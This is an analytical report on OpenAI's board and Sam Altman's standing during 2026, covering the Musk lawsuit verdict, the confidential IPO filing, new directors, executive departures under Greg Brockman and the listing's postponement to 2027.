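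The new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had run the listed travel company Expedia for 12 years. Under him Uber settled the trade secrets case and removed the extra voting power held by Kalanick and other early shareholders. It listed in May 2019 at a valuation of about $82 billion, and its shares fell by nearly 8% on the first day. Nobody can know what Uber would have been valued at under Kalanick, but a listing would have been hard to arrange while the scandals and the fight over the board continued.

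Uber's directors had a stronger case for change than OpenAI's did in April 2026. Uber was in open crisis, whereas Altman had just completed a record funding round. The five Uber investors who signed the demand for Kalanick's resignation also held about 40% of the votes, while OpenAI's investors could only try to persuade its directors. Appointing Taylor would have spared OpenAI a long search, and unlike Khosrowshahi, he already knew the company. But he had far less experience as a chief executive than Khosrowshahi, and he would have had to leave his own company.

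Uber listed nearly 23 months after Kalanick resigned. The same interval from April 2026 would have put OpenAI's listing in March 2028. Even half of it would have delayed the listing until spring 2027, past OpenAI's reported target.

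## What the board did from May to December 2026

OpenAI's directors are not known to have taken any steps to replace Altman between May and December 2026. Taylor supported him under oath in May, the company filed confidentially to go public in June, and three new directors joined between July and September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, meanwhile took over much of the daily running of the company. The board could have done all of this whether it trusted Altman or doubted him and preferred to wait.

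### Taylor's testimony

Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit on Monday 11 May, less than four weeks after the Journal printed his statement. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Taylor followed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, who had explained earlier that day why he helped to fire Altman.

Taylor's main evidence in Altman's favour was about conflicts of interest. He said Altman had been forthright about them and had sent a note detailing them before the board updated its policy, according to *Musks failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, a Reuters article in The Standard. Taylor's April statement was much less specific and did not mention Altman's investments.

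OpenAI announced a stronger conflict policy in March 2024. If Taylor meant that update, the directors could have learned from the note what Altman owned at the time, but not about his approach to Stoke Space in 2025 or his later proposal that OpenAI put $500 million into Helion. Whether they heard about those early enough depends on what Altman told them afterwards.

Taylor could also speak only about his own time on the board. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described how Altman had treated the previous directors, and Altman may have become more open after those directors fired him. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, gave similarly limited evidence when he said Altman had been honest with him "in all of my direct experiences".

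Other witnesses were much harsher. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cited eight people, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to others. Some were rivals or had fallen out with Altman, but Sutskever testified against his own financial interest. He estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and damage to Altman's reputation could easily have reduced its value. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, answered "Not always" after a long pause when a lawyer asked whether by autumn 2023 she had thought Altman was honest.

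A memo Murati wrote to Altman in September 2022 bears more directly on whether he could run a listed company. She complained that OpenAI claimed to focus on a few priorities but was really trying to "do-everything and do it fast". The early investor who called OpenAI unfocused in April 2026 was describing much the same problem.

On Tuesday Taylor testified about the xAI consortium's takeover offer, which came six months after Musk sued. He said he was surprised that for-profit investors wanted to buy the nonprofit, which "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). His testimony helped OpenAI portray Musk as a competitor seeking control, but it had no bearing on Altman's fitness for his job. Press accounts of the testimony do not mention anyone asking Taylor whether the directors wanted Altman to lead OpenAI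 through a listing.

Taylor's testimony is still the best evidence from these months that he trusted Altman, at least to disclose his interests. But Taylor also had his own work to defend, since he chaired the organisation Musk was suing, and Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring Taylor had announced the previous October.

Altman's resignation would be the simplest way for OpenAI to get a new chief executive, but in his testimony he did not sound as if he was about to leave. He said he would never have tried if he had known how difficult and painful the work would be, but that, apart from his family, it had been the most meaningful thing in his life.

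### The verdict

Musk asked the court to remove Altman as chief executive and Brockman as president, to unwind the for-profit conversion, and to award as much as $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he also wanted Altman off the board.

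If the judge had granted these requests, OpenAI would have lost its two most senior executives at once. The directors would have needed a new chief executive quickly, and they might well have chosen Taylor, because Musk was not trying to remove him, Simo was on leave, and Lightcap was no longer chief operating officer. Taylor therefore made his own promotion less likely by defending Altman.

The jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit on 18 May. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours before finding that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not have to follow it. She adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

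The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Altman was honest, and he kept his job without a ruling on that question. Molo had told them that OpenAI could not win if they did not believe Altman, but a claim filed too late fails whether or not its facts are true.

Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) had pointed out six days earlier that the trial would invite further scrutiny of Altman's leadership even if Musk lost. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer, told Reuters that the verdict removed the largest legal threat to a listing, but that every big investor reading the transcript would do "their own credibility analysis on Altman before they buy in". Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the verdict a "huge win" for Altman and OpenAI despite the damage to Altman's image.

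The directors kept Altman after the verdict, which is better evidence of what they thought of him than their keeping him during the trial. Dismissing him during the trial would have strengthened Musk's argument that he was unfit to lead, so even a board that wanted him out had good reason to wait. The verdict, which Reuters reported could be difficult to appeal, largely removed that reason. The verdict itself is not evidence of the directors' opinion, because it was the court's decision.

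### The June filing

About three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had filed confidentially with the SEC. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's draft registration statement before competitors and the public see it. The company must publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and it can revise or withdraw the draft until then.

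In June the directors were not yet personally liable for Altman's account of the business in the filing, because the SEC does not require anyone to sign a confidential draft. They would take on that liability only when they signed the public version.

The draft would have had to describe OpenAI's management, presumably with Altman as chief executive. OpenAI could have amended that part if he left, though its lawyers would also have had to explain the change and rewrite the warnings about the company's dependence on him. The filing shows that the board was willing to prepare for a listing with Altman in charge, but it is weak evidence that the directors had decided to keep him as chief executive through the listing.

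### Two bank chiefs and a safety researcher

In July, David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Dina said the appointments added Wall Street experience ahead of a possible listing in 2027.

Vélez took Nubank public in New York in 2021, which gave OpenAI a director who had led his own company through an IPO, as neither Altman nor Taylor had. He could advise Altman on what large funds would ask, and could also tell the other directors, from experience, if he thought Altman was not up to leading an IPO. Vince runs a bank that has to answer to regulators and public shareholders. OpenAI would want both men before a listing whether it intended to keep its chief executive or replace him. The appointments therefore suggest that the company was preparing for an IPO,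 but they are little evidence of who would lead it.

The additions to the company's board changed the number of votes needed to dismiss a chief executive. If nobody left, the board grew from seven members to nine, eight of whom were not employees. The reported bylaw requires the votes of two-thirds of the nonemployee directors, although it may instead count all directors. Either way, a dismissal would take six votes.

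| Who counts towards the two-thirds | Votes needed in April, with Altman and Taylor standing aside | Votes needed after July, with both standing aside |
|---|---|---|
| Nonemployee directors | 4 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
| All directors | 5 of 5 | 6 of 7 |

The larger board made Altman slightly safer on the first reading, since a campaign against him would now need six-sevenths of the directors without a personal interest instead of four-fifths, but slightly less safe on the second, because a single director could no longer save him. A shareholder who wanted Taylor to succeed Altman also had to persuade two more directors, both of whom had just agreed to join a board that supported Altman.

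In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on keeping advanced AI under human control. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 called him a well-known AI doomsayer in its headline. His appointment is hard to explain as a way of reassuring investors, who might fear he would want to delay profitable products.

A more likely explanation is the Foundation's responsibility for safety, along with its agreement with California. Under the agreement, OpenAI needed a second Foundation director from outside the company's board by October 2026. Kolter had been the only one. Christiano could fill that role as long as he stayed off the company's board.

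Christiano and Kolter could decide a close vote on Altman. With Altman and Taylor standing aside, the Foundation's board would have nine voters, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. If those seven split four to three, whichever side Christiano and Kolter both joined would win, assuming a simple majority is enough. Both would owe their loyalty only to the mission, so they might turn against a chief executive they considered reckless, but the prospect of a higher share price under Taylor should not sway them.

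### Departures and Brockman's new role

OpenAI's management changed much more than its board. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026) reported that Simo stepped down in July, after less than a year, to focus on recovering from a chronic illness. Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026).

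Other departures followed. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of the top safety and policy executives was due to leave on 24 July, after several former colleagues had already moved to Anthropic. By late August, more than a dozen executives, including the chief marketing officer, had recently left their posts, according to InternetUA's *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on the technology news site TechCrunch.

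| Area | Position in April 2026 | Change by November |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Fidji Simo, on medical leave | Simo stepped down in July, and Brockman took over |
| Operations | Brad Lightcap, moved to special projects that month | Lightcap was among the departures by August |
| Revenue | Denise Dresser | Dali Rajic replaced her in August |
| Data centres | Chris Malone | Malone left in August after a reorganisation |
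| Communications | Vacant | Jill Hazelbaker accepted the job in November |

Some executives left for health reasons, others as Altman cut expensive side projects to concentrate on making money. Malone had reported directly to Brockman until OpenAI put the infrastructure team under a vice president, Sachin Katti. Malone's departure was one of the more worrying for investors, since computing capacity was OpenAI's main advantage over its rivals. None of the reports attributes these changes to the board, so they are not evidence that the directors were planning for a successor.

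Two of the replacements made it easier to keep Altman. Rajic had been president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year* (2026). Taylor's experience in selling to businesses was one of his strongest qualifications for Altman's job, and OpenAI now had Rajic to lead its sales without changing its chief executive.

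Hazelbaker, who came from Uber, had turned OpenAI down in the spring (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*). The post had been empty for ten months. She may have thought the company was steadier by November, or OpenAI may have improved its offer.

Brockman gained the most from the reshuffle. The newsletter piece *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an article by the technology site The Verge headlined "It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now". Altman was still chief executive, but Brockman ran daily operations, and his responsibilities had expanded with each departure. The product and infrastructure teams reported to him. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, told TechCrunch that he liked to say everyone ultimately reported to Brockman.

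This made Brockman the obvious person to take over in an emergency. If Altman had fallen ill in April, the directors would have had to choose among a president with a narrower job, a product chief on medical leave and a chair with his own company to run. By late August Brockman already managed most of the work. He had also helped to found OpenAI and, unlike Taylor, would not have to leave another company.

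Brockman would be a much less convincing choice for the shareholders who had suggested Taylor. He had never run a listed company, and the investments he shared with Altman would bring some of the same conflicts of interest. He had resigned in protest when the board fired Altman in 2023, and he might refuse to replace Altman if it fired him again.

Brockman's record as a manager was mixed too. He built much of OpenAI's early infrastructure but lost most of his management duties when Altman became chief executive in 2019. InternetUA cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* for the view that he then became disruptive and encouraged internal rivalries that contributed to the 2023 crisis, though nobody disputed his contribution to GPT-4. He took a short leave in 2024.

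Employees did not always follow Brockman in 2026 either. Lovely reported in October that staff had forced him to back down in an internal dispute. Lovely's account begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a company post about AI policy. Staff who resisted Brockman as president might resist him just as much if the board promoted him.

The summer's changes did little to improve OpenAI's options for a planned succession, because several executives whom the directors might have tested in larger jobs had left. InternetUA did not name Sarah Friar, the finance chief, among the departures. She was one of the few remaining senior executives with experience of a stock-market listing, but her reported disagreements with Altman would make her an awkward choice while he remained on the board.

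Altman's own position is less clear. A chief executive who hands daily operations to a trusted colleague can concentrate on raising money and on research, but he also becomes easier to replace because others learn to run the company without him. The arrangement is consistent with a board that was happy to let Altman do the parts of the job he was best at, or with one that wanted to depend on him less, but there is no evidence that the directors asked for it.

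### The listing moves to 2027

In the spring, OpenAI was reportedly aiming to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. The June filing kept that possible, but by July Dina was writing about a possible 2027 debut, and in late August Parekh gave 2027 as the target. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment".

Altman's explanation may well be sincere. The Foundation appointed Christiano the same month, which suggests that OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously. But expectations for the listing had already moved to 2027 before Altman gave this reason, so it probably does not explain the whole delay. Earlier doubts among executives, including Friar, about the company's readiness may also have contributed. A listing would also have revealed OpenAI's accounts at about the same time as those of Anthropic, which was reportedly profitable.

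The delay meant that shareholders who doubted Altman would have to wait longer to sell. If OpenAI had listed in October 2026, a standard 180-day lock-up would have let them sell in April 2027. Even if it listed in the first week of January, they would have to wait until July. OpenAI had also reportedly wanted to list before Anthropic, but Anthropic went public first, on 19 November. Anyone who had thought in April that Altman was the wrong person to manage a listing could now cite a missed target.

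At the same time, the question they had raised became less urgent, because the directors no longer had to decide within months who would present OpenAI to investors. They could wait to see how Altman and Brockman worked together and whether sales to businesses recovered under Rajic.

The delay of the IPO to the second half of 2027 also made a change of chief executive less risky, because someone who took over at the start of that year could show investors at least two quarters of results before the listing. But Altman himself announced the postponement, and nothing suggests that the directors delayed the IPO to make room for a successor.

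Altman's announcement suggests that the board still trusted him in September to speak for the company about going public, the subject that had prompted the doubts. Going public is a decision for the board, yet Altman was the one who announced that it would not happen that year and explained why. Directors who were about to remove him would probably not have left that to him.

### Altman and Taylor at the end of the year

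Altman was still giving interviews as OpenAI's leader in late August, when Time published *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), in which the company's leaders set out their plans for its future. He was still chief executive on 18 November, when *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Get Roasted in New 'Artificial' Trailer* (Gil, 2026) described *Artificial*, a forthcoming comedy drama directed by Luca Guadagnino. The film, in which Andrew Garfield plays an unflattering version of Altman, will remind a wide audience of the accusations against him while OpenAI is trying to win over investors.

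Taylor chaired both boards in July and appears to have stayed in both posts. He was also still running Sierra, which announced its latest funding round on 23 November. Investors in a fast-growing young company normally expect its chief executive to stay. Taylor could still have left for OpenAI, but he would have had to explain the move to investors who had just backed him.

No new reports appear to have emerged since April that OpenAI's shareholders or directors wanted Taylor, or anyone else, to replace Altman. Private discussions may have continued without being reported, since the public learned of the earlier ones only because people spoke to the Journal. By December Taylor was in his fourth year in a post he had described as temporary, and Altman had outlasted most of the executives who had worked directly under him in the spring.
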